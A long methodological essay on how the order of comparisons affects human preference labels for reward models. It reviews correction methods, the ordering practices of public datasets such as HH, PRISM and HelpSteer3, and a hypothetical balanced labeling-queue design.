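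Wu's lowest reversal rate, 10%, damages the example pair slightly more than shifts of 1 in each direction. A lean of 0.28 is equivalent to a reversal rate of less than 1%. Order noise of that size would be hard to detect in a reward model but would do little harm. The experiment is less informative about bias, because Wu's main reversals were random.

Bias is also harder to detect. Wu left the test labels unaltered, but an ordinary project collects its training and test labels from the same annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a bias shared by both sets would not show up in measured accuracy.

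Annotators are unlikely to find the affected labels themselves. In a separate experiment, Wu had 50 crowd workers compare 20 pairs of responses each. After four of the choices, the page asking for an explanation showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. The workers objected in only 18 of 200 cases. Of the remaining explanations, 42 matched the substituted response, 69 matched the original choice, and 71 were too vague to match either.

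The page showed only one response, so participants couldn't compare it with the other, and some may have noticed the substitution without objecting. The substitution also came after the choice, so the result doesn't show that the original choices were wrong. But it suggests that asking annotators to review their old labels would catch few errors.

### Fitting order terms and removing them at use

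Search engines have a similar problem, since people click on the top results partly because they are at the top. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analyzes a common remedy, the two-tower model. One part of the model scores how relevant a result is, the other estimates the effect of its position, and their sum determines the predicted chance of a click. Engineers train both parts together but use only the relevance part to rank results.

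A reward model can use the same method with the order terms from the carryover regression:

$$\text{log-odds of choosing } L = r_L - r_R + \delta + \lambda z + \kappa_k (f_L - f_R)$$

The network produces the scores r. The other terms are the constant lean to the left, the carryover of side and the carryover of content. After training, the team sets the order terms to a reference value and uses only the scores.

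This can also undo the shrinkage. If the data show which annotators had a shift of +1 and which had −1, the model fits log-odds of 2 and 0 and recovers the true difference of 1. The standard error rises by 20% if the model has to estimate the shift from this pair alone, and by 10% if other comparisons have already determined it. The estimate rises by 25%, so its relative precision improves slightly. The terms can't correct for shifts that the data don't explain, such as those caused by an annotator's mood.

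The natural reference value for the side terms is zero, but the team has to choose one for content. Using the average mix of predecessors changes little, because ordinary training already estimates approximately that average. Using ordinary comparisons as the reference removes the difference between them and other predecessors but bases the estimate on fewer labels.

Suppose a project has 10,000 evenly matched pairs in which one response is 100 words longer, and a quarter of these pairs follow an ordinary comparison. The estimated weight on the extra 100 words has a standard error of 0.02 if the model omits the preceding comparison, and 0.04 if the model includes it with ordinary comparisons as the reference. The correction therefore makes the estimate more accurate only if the bias it removes is larger than about 0.035.

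The method also needs the order of items to vary. Hager and colleagues prove that the data must show the same or similar items in different positions, with enough overlap to connect all the positions. In their simulation of a million search sessions, a model with a separate parameter for each document got the position effects wrong when the ranking was fixed, but recovered them once some rankings were random. Models that scored documents from their features recovered the effects even with a fixed ranking, provided they had the right form.

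When the models had the wrong form, errors in relevance distorted the estimated position effects, and more so as the rankings became less random. The same could happen in a labeling project that sorts comparisons by difficulty. If the reward model misjudges difficult pairs, the fit may include those errors in its estimate of the effect of queue position.

Some leaderboards already add such terms to the Bradley–Terry model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking in which users compare the model they are talking to with another. The analysis includes a constant, a term for the model already in the conversation, and terms for length, formatting and loading time. Adjusting for the last three terms moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Arena, another public leaderboard, adjusts for length and formatting, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts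 an automated benchmark for length.

Adjusting for length is riskier than adjusting for a randomized order, because nobody assigned the lengths at random and a longer answer may really be better. Scale AI and Arena warn that unobserved factors may still affect their results.

### Reweighting and batch debiasing

Reweighting changes how much each label counts, so that the data represent a different mix of orders. In an earlier example, A won 63% of the time when dangerous requests made up a quarter of the queue, and 68% when they made up 5%. To get the 68% figure from the first queue, the team multiplies the weight of each label that follows a dangerous request by 0.05/0.25, or 0.2, and the weight of every other label by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27.

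Reweighting requires no model of how carryover works, but the team must know the probability of each order and have data for every kind of predecessor in the target mix. It also reduces precision. In the example, 10,000 weighted labels are about as informative as 8,200 unweighted ones. Reweighting from 5% dangerous requests to 25% would lower that to about 5,400, because a few labels would have most of the weight. Hager and colleagues found that reweighting reduced the distortion when rankings varied but not when the ranking was fixed. It also can't correct for a shared queue order.

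A third method, from *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches* (Zhuang, Parameswaran and colleagues, 2015), models how workers judge several items shown on one page. In the model, a worker sometimes judges each item independently and sometimes ranks the items, decides how many should be positive and marks that many from the top. When workers rank, a mildly rude comment may pass as acceptable because a worse one is next to it. The researchers use items with known labels to estimate how often workers use each approach, then infer the remaining labels from that estimate.

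They applied this to comments on LinkedIn posts, which workers checked for inappropriate content in groups of five. According to the fitted model, workers judged comments independently 79% of the time. The corrected labels matched those of trained employees about 96% of the time. They found 87% of the inappropriate comments, while simple majority voting found fewer than 80%. In simulations, collecting more labels made majority voting worse, because workers expected too few positive items and the votes converged on the wrong answer.

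The LinkedIn test had about 40 judgments per comment, whereas many preference datasets have one per comparison. It also dealt with items shown on the same page rather than in sequence. *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies* (Mozer, Pashler and colleagues, 2010) addresses sequences, but for ratings, where people use recent items as reference points. Adapting it to preferences would require a new model of how annotators choose, and some comparisons with trustworthy labels to fit that model.

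A team that can't trace a bias to particular labels can still limit its effect on the language model. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest reward penalty that stops a feature from becoming more common than it was before policy training. It requires a reliable way to detect the feature, and they did not test the penalty in training. The penalty would also block increases that annotators actually wanted, so it is better suited to limiting agreement with false beliefs than to limiting length or caution.

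### When to relabel instead

If annotators worked in independent random orders, relabeling old comparisons is usually a worse use of money than labeling new ones. For an evenly matched pair, order-effect shifts of 0.4 in each direction account for only about 4% of the variance of a single label, and the rest is randomness in the choice. A second label reduces both sources of variance, but a new comparison costs the same and also adds a new prompt and two new responses.

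Extra labels reduce error less when annotators share an order. Suppose that 15 annotators label an evenly matched pair after the same predecessor, which shifts their log-odds by 0.4 up or down. The measured win rate is typically off by 16 percentage points. Adding 15 annotators with the same order reduces the typical error to 13 points, while giving each of those new annotators a separate random order reduces it to 10. Fitting order terms cannot replace random orders when a shared order has aliased the order effects with the pairs' true win rates.

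The test set is often the best place to start relabeling, because it is small and teams use it to judge every reward model they train. The team can place an ordinary comparison before each test pair, so that a bias caused by a particular kind of preceding comparison doesn't affect both the training and test labels.

For the training data, the team can relabel a sample before paying to relabel the rest. New labels may also differ from the old ones because time has passed or the annotators have changed, so the team should randomly assign some annotators to the old order and others to new orders. With 2,000 independent labels from each group, the team could reliably detect a difference of about 4.4 percentage points in how often the longer response wins.

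## How preference labeling is ordered in practice

To measure or correct a sequence effect, a team needs to randomize the order of comparisons and record it. Published descriptions of preference datasets rarely show that a project did either. They usually cover the annotators and quality checks, but not how the software chose the next comparison.

### Early pipelines

For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, all with the same preceding task. If that task had made the labeler less patient with long answers, it could have biased all 36. OpenAI kept the pairs from each ranking together during training because the reward model overfitted when it treated them as separate examples. An analyst measuring carryover should also group these pairs, since 36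 pairs with the same preceding task provide far less evidence than 36 separate comparisons. For most prompts, OpenAI collected only one labeler's ranking to save money.

Anthropic collected its 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data, often called HH, through live conversations. A crowd worker wrote a message, picked one of two replies and continued from there. Because each choice helped determine the next comparison, that comparison can't be used for the placebo test.

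In the last stage of this work, Anthropic updated its models about once a week. Meta did something similar for Llama 2 in 2023, collecting labels in weekly batches as the chat model improved. Each new version of the chat model needed fresh comparisons because a reward model becomes less accurate when it scores responses unlike those in its training data. But with this schedule, the effects of time can't be separated from the effects of model version unless some old comparisons are repeated in later batches.

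The HH annotators labeled enough comparisons to make drift measurable. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) lists 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators. That is an average of almost 1,500 each, well above the roughly 500 that the drift model of Vloeberghs and colleagues needs. However, the public HH records do not identify the annotators, so outsiders cannot put one person's labels in order.

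### Live conversations

PRISM also comes from live conversations, but it is documented much more fully. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 participants talked to 21 language models. In the opening turn, up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The top-rated model then supplied two answers in each later turn.

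The software recorded the slider as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number from participants. This was partly to prevent carryover, where scores in one conversation depend on scores in another. The researchers also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, partly to reduce fatigue.

Participants controlled much of the order. They had to complete two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial, and they chose the type before writing each opening prompt. If most people left the controversial conversations until last, an analyst could not easily separate the effect of the topic from the effect of fatigue.

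In later turns, participants compared two answers from the same model. Such answers resemble each other more than answers from different models do, and Kirk and colleagues found that their scores also differed less, so choices tend to become harder as a conversation goes on. If preferences looked less consistent in later turns, the cause might be fatigue or just closer comparisons. Only 8,011 of the 27,172 sets of ratings (29%) come from opening turns, where no earlier choice in the conversation had determined which model would answer.

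These problems matter more when developers want to adapt a model to one person, as *PRISM-X* (2026) does with the PRISM ratings. The median participant made 19 comparisons. If an early conversation changed how a participant judged later ones, averaging across participants to cancel the change would also remove the individual tastes that the developers want to learn.

Arena, the public leaderboard, likewise lets visitors write their own prompts. It shows answers from two anonymous models on random sides and asks which is better. Its 2023 release of 33,000 comparisons included anonymized user IDs and timestamps, so an analyst can reconstruct the order of a frequent visitor's votes within that sample. That order isn't random, though, because a visitor may have chosen the second prompt in reaction to the first.

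### Comparisons prepared in advance

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 is closer to the queues that crossover methods assume, since the prompts and responses existed before the annotators started. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs of responses, each judged independently by three to five people on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). The responses came from 17 models that were popular when the work began in August 2024, so annotators were not labeling a newer model version with each batch.

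Wang and colleagues report an average score of −0.003 and conclude that position bias was low. But this average combines leans in opposite directions. For the 8,857 coding pairs, the average is −0.128 with a standard deviation of 1.923. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is

$$\frac{1.923}{\sqrt{8{,}857}} \approx 0.020$$

The lean toward Response 1 in coding is about six standard errors from zero. The averages for the other three subsets are slightly positive and nearly cancel it when the subsets are combined. The coding lean is still small. If every score were −2 or 2, it would correspond to Response 1 winning 53% of the time instead of 50%.

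Annotators may not have caused this lean, because the better models may have appeared more often in one position, as Wang and colleagues note. Random placement would make that unlikely in a dataset this large, but the description of the data collection does not mention randomization. An average near zero also does not rule out alternation, because an annotator who keeps switching sides chooses each side about equally often.

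To improve quality, NVIDIA kept the three most similar scores for each pair and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than two points. This filter can remove a label influenced by the annotator's previous task if the other annotators saw the pair after different tasks. If all the annotators had the same previous task, they might make the same error, and the filter would keep it. Filtering also removes disagreements that an analyst could use to study order effects. The records in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* contain scores and short reasons but no annotator IDs, timestamps or queue positions.

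Skipped tasks are also part of the sequence, but they leave no label. The guidelines told annotators to flag and skip certain tasks, including requests for unsafe content or medical advice. NVIDIA tried to filter out unsafe material beforehand, but an annotator would have read any request that slipped through before skipping it, and that could affect the next judgment. In a log of completed labels alone, the wrong task would appear to precede that judgment.

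*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 annotators in five countries chose the best of four responses in conversations of two to four turns. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses in both collection periods, April to May and September to October 2025. Differences between the periods therefore can't come from a change of model version, though they could still come from a change in who took part.

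Every annotator started with prompts the researchers had prepared and then moved on to prompts of their own, so the type of prompt is aliased with position in the queue. If annotators became more willing to accept cautious answers in the second part, the cause could be practice, fatigue or the topics they had chosen. The researchers used the prepared prompts to measure how much annotators disagree about the same prompt, so that measurement describes annotators early in their work.

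The four responses in the first turn also differed by design. The model wrote three together to represent different values, and the researchers added a default answer as the fourth. If the default always appeared last, annotators' habit of choosing the last option would look like a preference for default answers. The description of the collection procedure does not mention whether the software shuffled the responses.

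In the table, "undisclosed" means that the published description of the data collection omits the information. The team may still have randomized or recorded that part of the process.

| Dataset | Order of tasks | Side or position | Labels per comparison | Same order for all annotators? | Did the models change over time? | Information about order released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Mostly one | Undisclosed | Partly | None; the data are private |
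| HH | Annotators' own messages, following the chosen reply | Undisclosed | One | No | Yes, about weekly in the last stage | No annotator IDs, timestamps or queue positions |
| Llama 2 | Annotators' own prompts, in weekly batches | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No | Yes | None; the data are private |
| PRISM | Participants' own choice | Released order is random, not the order on screen | One | No | No, the same 21 models | Annotator IDs |
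| HelpSteer3 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Three to five collected, up to three released | Undisclosed | No, the same 17 models | No annotator IDs, timestamps or queue positions |
| Community Alignment | Prepared prompts, then annotators' own | Undisclosed | At least ten annotators for 2,582 prompts | Undisclosed for the prepared prompts | No, one model | Annotator IDs and collection period, but no timestamps or queue positions |
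| Arena, 2023 release | Visitors' own prompts | Random | One | No | Yes | User IDs and timestamps |

Public datasets may also be a poor guide to private ones. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire specialists to label data, and outsiders cannot see how those companies order the work.

### Why teams do not simply shuffle

HelpSteer3 shows why projects often divide comparisons by topic. NVIDIA required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming and fluency for other languages. A random draw from all 40,476 pairs would have sent Korean prompts to people who cannot read Korean. Grouping comparisons by topic also spares annotators from switching between sets of guidelines.

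Dividing the work this way makes topics harder to compare. The vendor Translated managed the multilingual annotators, and Scale AI managed the rest. The multilingual annotators gave mild preferences more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The data can't show which explanation is right, because each vendor labeled its own topics. Sorting by topic also puts similar items next to each other, and carryover in ratings was stronger between similar items.

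Some teams choose comparisons by how much they expect to learn from them. Pairs of similar quality give more information per label than pairs with a clear winner, so selecting them can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. But it also fills the queue with the comparisons whose labels are most likely to change because of order effects. If the software updates its selection after every label, each choice also influences which comparisons come next, much as each choice in a live conversation influences what follows.

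In the automated mode of SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's labeling service, people first label a random sample. A model trained on that sample labels the items it can classify confidently, and people then label another batch of the remaining items. Later human tasks are therefore harder on average, so a fall in agreement late in the project would not by itself be evidence of fatigue.

With a priority queue, a team can get labels for a model it plans to release next week before it finishes a larger, less urgent batch. Labelbox, a commercial tool, lets teams assign priorities to batches. In Argilla, an open-source tool, a team sets how many responses each item needs, and finished items leave the queue. Slow annotators then get whatever the fast ones have not completed, so one person's queue depends on how others work.

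A tool's default settings can give annotators a shared order that the team never chose. Label Studio, another open-source tool, serves tasks in sequence unless the team selects random sampling. If a team uploads a file sorted by topic, asks several people to label every item and keeps the default, those people will see the topics in roughly the same order.

### Reporting standards in other fields

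Medical journals expect more detail. The CONSORT statement is a checklist for reporting randomized trials. In *CONSORT 2010 statement*, Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) adapted 14 of the checklist's 25 items to crossover trials. Researchers should explain why they chose a crossover design, how many periods it had and how long they lasted, whether there was a washout, and how they considered carryover. They should also report how they generated the random sequences and how many participants dropped out in each sequence and period.

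Dwan and colleagues ask researchers to justify assuming that carryover is negligible, rather than test for it, and recommend publishing the results for each treatment in each period. A labeling project could similarly report how the software ordered the tasks, how long sessions lasted, how many tasks people skipped and how choices changed over the queue.

In a 2019 guide to best practices for human evaluation of generated text, van der Lee and colleagues similarly recommended reducing order and learning effects through counterbalancing or random ordering, and reporting the method used. The guide doesn't cover collecting training data, but its advice applies there too, because people also judge several texts in a row.

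Trial researchers have not always reported these details. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* reviewed 83 glaucoma trials. Researchers tried to deal with carryover in the analysis in 17% of the trials and discussed it in 14%. They gave separate results for the first period in only 19%, and included a diagram of how participants moved through the study in two trials. These gaps show why crossover trials needed a reporting checklist, but the trials predate it, so they can't show whether it works. Dwan and colleagues cite evidence that researchers report trials with two parallel groups better when they use CONSORT.

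A newer extension, by McKenzie and colleagues, covers trials in which whole groups of participants switch treatments. Its 28 items include one on data sharing, which would be especially useful in labeling. Slot numbers help readers more than a written claim that the order was random, because readers can use them to check that claim and run their own carryover analysis.

### Treating labels as measurements

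Ghafouri and colleagues want dataset creators to go further and test whether labels measure preferences at all. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real preference, a constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot, and a measurement artifact comes from a faulty or misunderstood task. They argue that before combining the labels, developers should exclude or give less weight to non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and repair faulty tasks.

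In PRISM, the researchers found 683 cases in which one person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers then classified 44 inconsistent ratings of exactly the same exchange, judging 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. These shares describe only ratings that had already changed a lot, so they do not mean that most PRISM ratings are non-attitudes.

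The result is also less worrying for comparisons than for ratings, because a change in a participant's general standard mostly cancels out when they compare two responses. The other replies on the screen may also have changed between the two occasions, and a plain greeting can look duller beside a funny one than beside three other plain greetings. To test whether a comparison is stable, a team has to show both responses again.

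The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise. But the scale may explain part of this pattern. Someone who rates almost every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high harm ratings and high consistency can occur together even if the more consistent annotators have no firmer preferences.

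Another reason to be careful when filtering by consistency in a preference project is that repeated choices between close responses often disagree by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues treat agreement near 50% between an annotator's repeated binary choices as a likely sign of non-attitudes. But an annotator could also look unreliable because they happened to receive many close pairs or worked on a queue that deliberately selected them. A fair score would compare each annotator's agreement with the agreement expected for the pairs they labeled.

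Their proposed checks overlap with the tools for studying order. They recommend repeating items across sessions, rewording equivalent items, showing the same pair in the opposite order and including several items that concern the same value. Reversing a pair measures the effect of which side a response appears on, but none of the four checks isolates carryover unless the software also varies what comes before the repeated items.

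Experiments on the labeling interface independently support the idea that labels are measurements. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared short clips of a vehicle moving through a simple game. Some participants learned to judge a clip by its total reward, which includes coins collected and penalties for each move. Others learned to judge how close the vehicle's decisions were to the best possible ones. Training moved people's choices close to the rule they had learned. Changing only the wording of the question also worked in some settings but not all.

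When participants had to apply a learned rule to a new kind of task, one of the rules no longer had any effect, possibly because participants were tired from the training. Judging game clips differs from judging written answers, so these results can't be used to estimate how strongly guidelines affect preference labels. They do suggest that a team should record when it changes its instructions or retrains its annotators. Otherwise, the team could mistake the effect of new guidelines for drift.

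### The case against more elaborate designs

A live conversation cannot be fully planned, because the next prompt does not exist until the annotator writes it. Even when the comparisons are ready in advance, annotators skip tasks, take breaks and leave early. In the earlier example, perfect balance between classes would reduce the variance of a large project's estimates by less than 1%, and few teams would accept much extra complexity for that.

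Ghafouri and colleagues expect the main objection to their proposal to be that every repeated item takes the place of a new one. They reply that a small set of repeats can be informative, but they don't say how large it must be. If a project used 500 of its 10,000 labels as repeats and annotators gave the same answer 70% of the time, the 95% interval would run from about 66% to 74%. That is precise enough to distinguish fairly consistent annotators from nearly random ones, but not to detect a small carryover effect. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting labels by such checks improves a reward model.

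Developers can also point out that current methods produce useful models. The best reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, about ten points above earlier leaders, so the labels clearly contain a lot of information about quality. We can't tell from this score whether labeling order biased them, because NVIDIA did not train the same model on labels collected in a different order.

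None of these objections applies to recording the order. For each task, the software can store the annotator, the slot, which side each response appeared on and any skip, with almost no extra effort. Publishing exact timestamps could make annotators easier to identify, but slot numbers and the time since a session began reveal much less. A developer that hires annotators through a vendor should ask for these fields before work starts, because otherwise the vendor may not keep or hand over the full sequence.

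## A labeling queue designed from start to finish

A team that has all its comparisons before labeling starts can plan the whole queue. The design below is a hypothetical example with round numbers. It collects two labels for each of 6,000 comparisons from a pool of 40 annotators and lets the team estimate how one kind of comparison affects the label given to the next one.

### Filling 33 slots

Each annotator works through ten sessions of 33 slots. The first slot holds an opening comparison, included only to give slot 2 a known predecessor. The other 32 hold 30 new comparisons and two hidden repeats.

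| Type of comparison | Per session | In all 400 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1 | 400 |
| New | 30 | 12,000 |
| Hidden repeat | 2 | 800 |
| Total | 33 | 13,200 |

Only the 12,000 new labels are usable, so the extra labels raise the cost by 10%. At 90 seconds per comparison, a session takes about 50 minutes and the project takes 330 hours.

The comparisons belong to the same four classes as before: close and ordinary (1), close and sensitive (2), clear and ordinary (3), and clear and sensitive (4). Each class has 1,500 comparisons, which assumes that the team has that many sensitive ones. A serially balanced order decides which class fills each slot. One session could look like this:

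| Slots | Classes in order |
|---|---|
| 1 (opening) | 1 |
| 2–17 | 1 2 3 1 4 4 1 3 2 2 4 3 3 4 2 1 |
| 18–33 | 1 2 4 3 3 4 2 2 3 1 4 4 1 3 2 1 |

Slots 2–17 follow the circle of 16 from the earlier example, and slots 18–33 follow it backward. Each half contains every ordered pair of classes once, so a session contains each pair twice and the 400 sessions contain each pair 800 times. Reversing a balanced sequence or renumbering its treatments keeps it balanced, as Nonyane and Theobald point out, so it is easy to produce more orders. Drawing a new random route for every session is better, because annotators can't learn the order.

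The software draws comparisons at random within each class, but it gives the two annotators who label the same comparison different predecessor classes. If their choices on the same comparison have a correlation of 0.3, using the same predecessor class for both would raise the variance of the carryover estimate by 30%. Using different classes lowers it by about 10%, because some of the variation specific to each comparison then cancels.

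A coin flip determines which of the two annotators sees response A on the left, and the other sees it on the right. Each annotator still sees the responses in random positions, and a constant preference for the left or right side mostly cancels between the two labels. Any two annotators share about eight comparisons on average, so the team can also estimate how their tastes differ.

Every session mixes responses from the old and new versions of the model and includes some comparisons of old with new. If the new version arrives only after session 5, the team must have held back a random set of old comparisons large enough to fill half of each later session. It would then have 6,000 labels on old comparisons from the first five sessions and 3,000 from the last five, enough to detect a change of about 3 percentage points in annotators' choices over time.

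Each session has two hidden repeats, one of an item from earlier in that session and one of an item from a previous session. In session 1, both come from that session. For each repeat, the software redraws which response appears on which side and uses a different predecessor class than the first time. If annotators repeat their choice about 70% of the time, 800 repeats measure that rate to within 3 points, while the 75 repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured it only to within 11. The 20 repeats per annotator measure each person's rate only to within 20 points, so the team shouldn't use them to rank individuals.

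### What the design can detect

Each class comes before 3,200 judgments, including repeats. With the earlier power formula, the smallest difference between two predecessor classes that the team could reliably detect is

$$2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{3{,}200}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points in how often annotators choose the longer response. This figure ignores clustering. If carryover varies across annotators with a standard deviation of 5 points, the threshold rises to 4.1.

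The team can lower the detection threshold by choosing its main question in advance. Comparing all sensitive predecessors with all ordinary ones puts 6,400 judgments on each side and lowers the threshold to 2.5 points, or 3.3 allowing for the same variation across annotators. Testing all six pairs of classes, with a correction for multiple tests, raises the threshold from 3.5 to 4.3 points before accounting for clustering. Comparing two of the 16 ordered pairs, with 800 judgments each, could reveal only differences of 7 points or more.

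Some judgments will be unusable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. Losing the same share here would raise the threshold from 3.5 to 3.8 points.

### What to log and what to decide beforehand

The software should store these fields for every slot, including skipped ones:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
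| Annotator code, session and slot | Reconstructing each person's order |
| Comparison, its class, and whether it is opening, new or repeated | Identifying the predecessor |
| Side of each response and the model version that wrote it | Separating side effects from version differences |
| Choice, or the reason for a skip | Finding out whether missing labels depend on order |
| Time shown, time submitted and active time | Measuring pace and breaks |
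| Version of the instructions | Distinguishing new guidelines from drift |
| Chance that the software would select this comparison | Reweighting after active selection |
| Other labeling work that day | Looking for carryover from other projects |

Active time excludes time away from the screen. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) recorded active time and keystrokes while crowd workers wrote reading comprehension questions. The last field would help test Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's idea that strain from safety work affects later preference labels. They propose approximating exposure by the share of sensitive prompts among an annotator's recent tasks, which this log would supply directly.

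Publishing such records would help other teams too. In *Annotation Curricula to Implicitly Train Non-Expert Annotators*, Lee, Klie and Gurevych (2021) ask researchers to release the order and times of annotations with their data. The telecommunications agency ITU (2023) asks that reports of picture-quality tests describe the materials, observers and methods as fully as possible.

Before session 1, the team writes down the main question, the rules for excluding labels, and the carryover regression it will run, including the placebo test and the method for computing standard errors. It also decides whether reward model training will include order terms, so that this choice doesn't later depend on the result of a significance test. Before collecting any real labels, it should test the whole analysis on labels from simulated annotators.

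### Breaks and session length

Existing schedules give only rough guidance on session length. *BanglaMemeX* (2026), which labeled 3,000 memes over three months, used blocks of 45 to 50 minutes with breaks of 10 to 15 minutes. It capped each day at 40 to 50 memes because annotators reported that their attention slipped beyond that. ITU's picture-quality standard limits sessions to about half an hour, according to Fora Soft's reference page on video testing. A 50-minute session is therefore reasonable, but nobody has shown that it is best for comparing AI responses.

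The standard also calls for about five uncounted presentations at the start of the first session and about three at the start of each later one, as Fora Soft explains. Doing the same here would add 880 judgments. Those presentations let viewers settle on how to use a rating scale, which comparisons don't have, so a practice round before session 1 and one uncounted comparison at the start of each session are probably enough.

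Over longer periods, accuracy on simple tasks seems to change little. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed crowd workers who completed at least 100 tasks. Average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking them. Malaviya and colleagues found that a question's place in a worker's sequence barely correlated with signs of low effort, though they asked people to write no more than 32 questions.

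This is weak evidence about preference labels, because crowd workers can stop when they get tired, while an annotator with a quota may keep going. Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in taste, since someone who grows impatient with long answers isn't making errors that a majority vote would catch.

Interruptions within a session may also cause problems. *Chain Reactions*, by Cai, Iqbal and Teevan, reports that Lasecki, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) found in *The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work* that delays and inserted tasks can hurt performance. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey, describes experiments in which occasional games and cartoons kept workers engaged and sped up their responses without reducing quality. But a cartoon could also change an annotator's mood and so affect later labels, adding another sequence effect to account for. The simplest choice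 is to take breaks only between sessions.

Breaks between sessions also help separate fatigue from practice, as long as rest doesn't undo learning. If attention falls during each session and recovers at the start of the next, fatigue is the likely cause. Steady change from session to session, with no recovery after breaks, looks more like practice or drift.

Comparing a pair of long research reports takes ten to fifteen minutes, so 33 slots would take about five and a half to eight hours. The team could instead use one turn around the circle, with an opening comparison followed by 16 others. Each ordered pair of classes would then occur once per session.

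### Starting with easy comparisons

Lee, Klie and Gurevych tested whether showing easy items first helps train annotators. They asked 40 volunteers to match tweets about Covid-19 to one of six misconceptions. Everyone began with the same ten tweets. One group then saw the next 50 in random order, another saw them from easiest to hardest, and two more saw them in orders based on software estimates of difficulty. The volunteers took an average of 27.3 seconds per tweet in random order and 21.2 seconds in the true easy-to-hard order. Accuracy was 84.7% and 85.6% respectively, which is not a significant difference.

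The time saving is less certain than the published p-value of about 0.000007 suggests. That value matches a test that treats the 500 time measurements in each group as independent, although only ten people produced them. If measurements from the same person were correlated at just 0.1, the difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The groups are also too small to rule out a change of several points in accuracy.

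Other experiments found little effect on quality. In *Chain Reactions*, crowd workers editing sentences started a complex task faster after simpler ones, but neither the time to complete it nor the quality changed. Yin, Chen and Sun found in *Task Sequence Design* that quality was similar whether a task followed an easier or a harder one. The prices of earlier tasks did affect quality, which is a reason to pay the same for every slot.

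An easy-to-hard queue also makes difficulty rise with slot number, so the team couldn't easily tell the effects of fatigue from those of harder comparisons. The team can avoid this by putting the easy-to-hard sequence in the practice round and starting the balanced order afterwards.

Practice won't remove every learning effect, so the analysis still needs terms for session and slot. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labeled attempts at social influence became faster and more confident, and noted more of the intentions, consequences and reactions involved.

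### Skips, departures and uneven speeds

An annotator who can't judge a comparison should be able to skip it. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a forced answer can hide uncertainty. The analysis should still treat the skipped comparison as the predecessor of the next one. The software can send the skipped comparison to a different annotator in a later slot reserved for the same class.

Skipping is a more serious problem when it depends on what came before. Suppose that annotators would choose the longer response half the time, but a sensitive predecessor makes an extra 4% of them skip, all of whom would have chosen the longer response. The longer response's share of the remaining labels then falls to 47.9%. The team would see about 2 points of carryover in the choices, even though order had only changed who answered. It should therefore report skip rates for each predecessor class alongside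 the carryover estimate.

Some annotators will leave for good. *Universally optimal crossover designs under subject dropout* (Zheng, 2013) cites research showing that dropout rates of 5% to 10% are common in crossover trials and can reach 25% in some fields. Dropout can make an efficient design inefficient, or even disconnect it so that some treatments can no longer be compared. Designs with a greater variety of sequences are less vulnerable to dropout.

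Every session is balanced separately, so an annotator who leaves between sessions reduces the number of labels but doesn't disturb the balance of the rest. If ten of the 40 annotators left halfway through, the team would lose 1,500 new labels and the detectable difference would rise from 3.5 to 3.7 points. Reserve annotators can take over the missing sessions with newly drawn orders.

Zheng's calculations assume that dropout is unrelated to the design or the outcomes. That may be wrong if distressing prompts drive people away. Half of the slots contain sensitive comparisons, so about half of the departures within a session should follow a sensitive comparison by chance. A much larger share would suggest that the queue is causing people to leave.

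Annotators also work at different speeds. In the three datasets that Hata and colleagues studied, the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the tasks. If that happened here, the 40 annotators would provide only as much information about differences between people as ten who each did the same number of tasks. If carryover varied by 5 points across annotators, the smallest detectable difference would then rise from 4.1 to 5.7 points. Assigning ten sessions to each person prevents this, because fast annotators finish early instead of doing more tasks.

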